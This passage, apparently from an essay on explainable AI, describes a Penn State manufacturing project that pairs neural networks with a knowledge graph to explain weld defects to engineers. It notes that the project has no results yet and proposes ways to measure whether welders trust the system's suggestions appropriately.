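Factories could be a better test than these short experiments, because workers there see the same system every day and find out when it was wrong. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, published in November 2026, describes a manufacturing project funded by the US Department of Energy. The system combines neural networks with a knowledge graph, a web of linked facts about machines, defects and their causes.

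In one of two planned case studies, a network will look for defects in welds at a Pennsylvania company. If the network detects porosity (small holes in the metal), the system will use its rules to trace the likely cause, perhaps an electrode moving too fast. It will then suggest a change for a welder to check. The other case study is about how General Motors divides work along an assembly line.

So far this is a plan, and Penn State gives no results for accuracy or for how workers respond to the explanations. The only before-and-after measurement it mentions is energy use. To find out whether the rules help people judge when to trust the system, the team would also need to record how often welders accept bad suggestions and reject good ones, and compare those rates with the rates for welders who see the same suggestions without the reasons.
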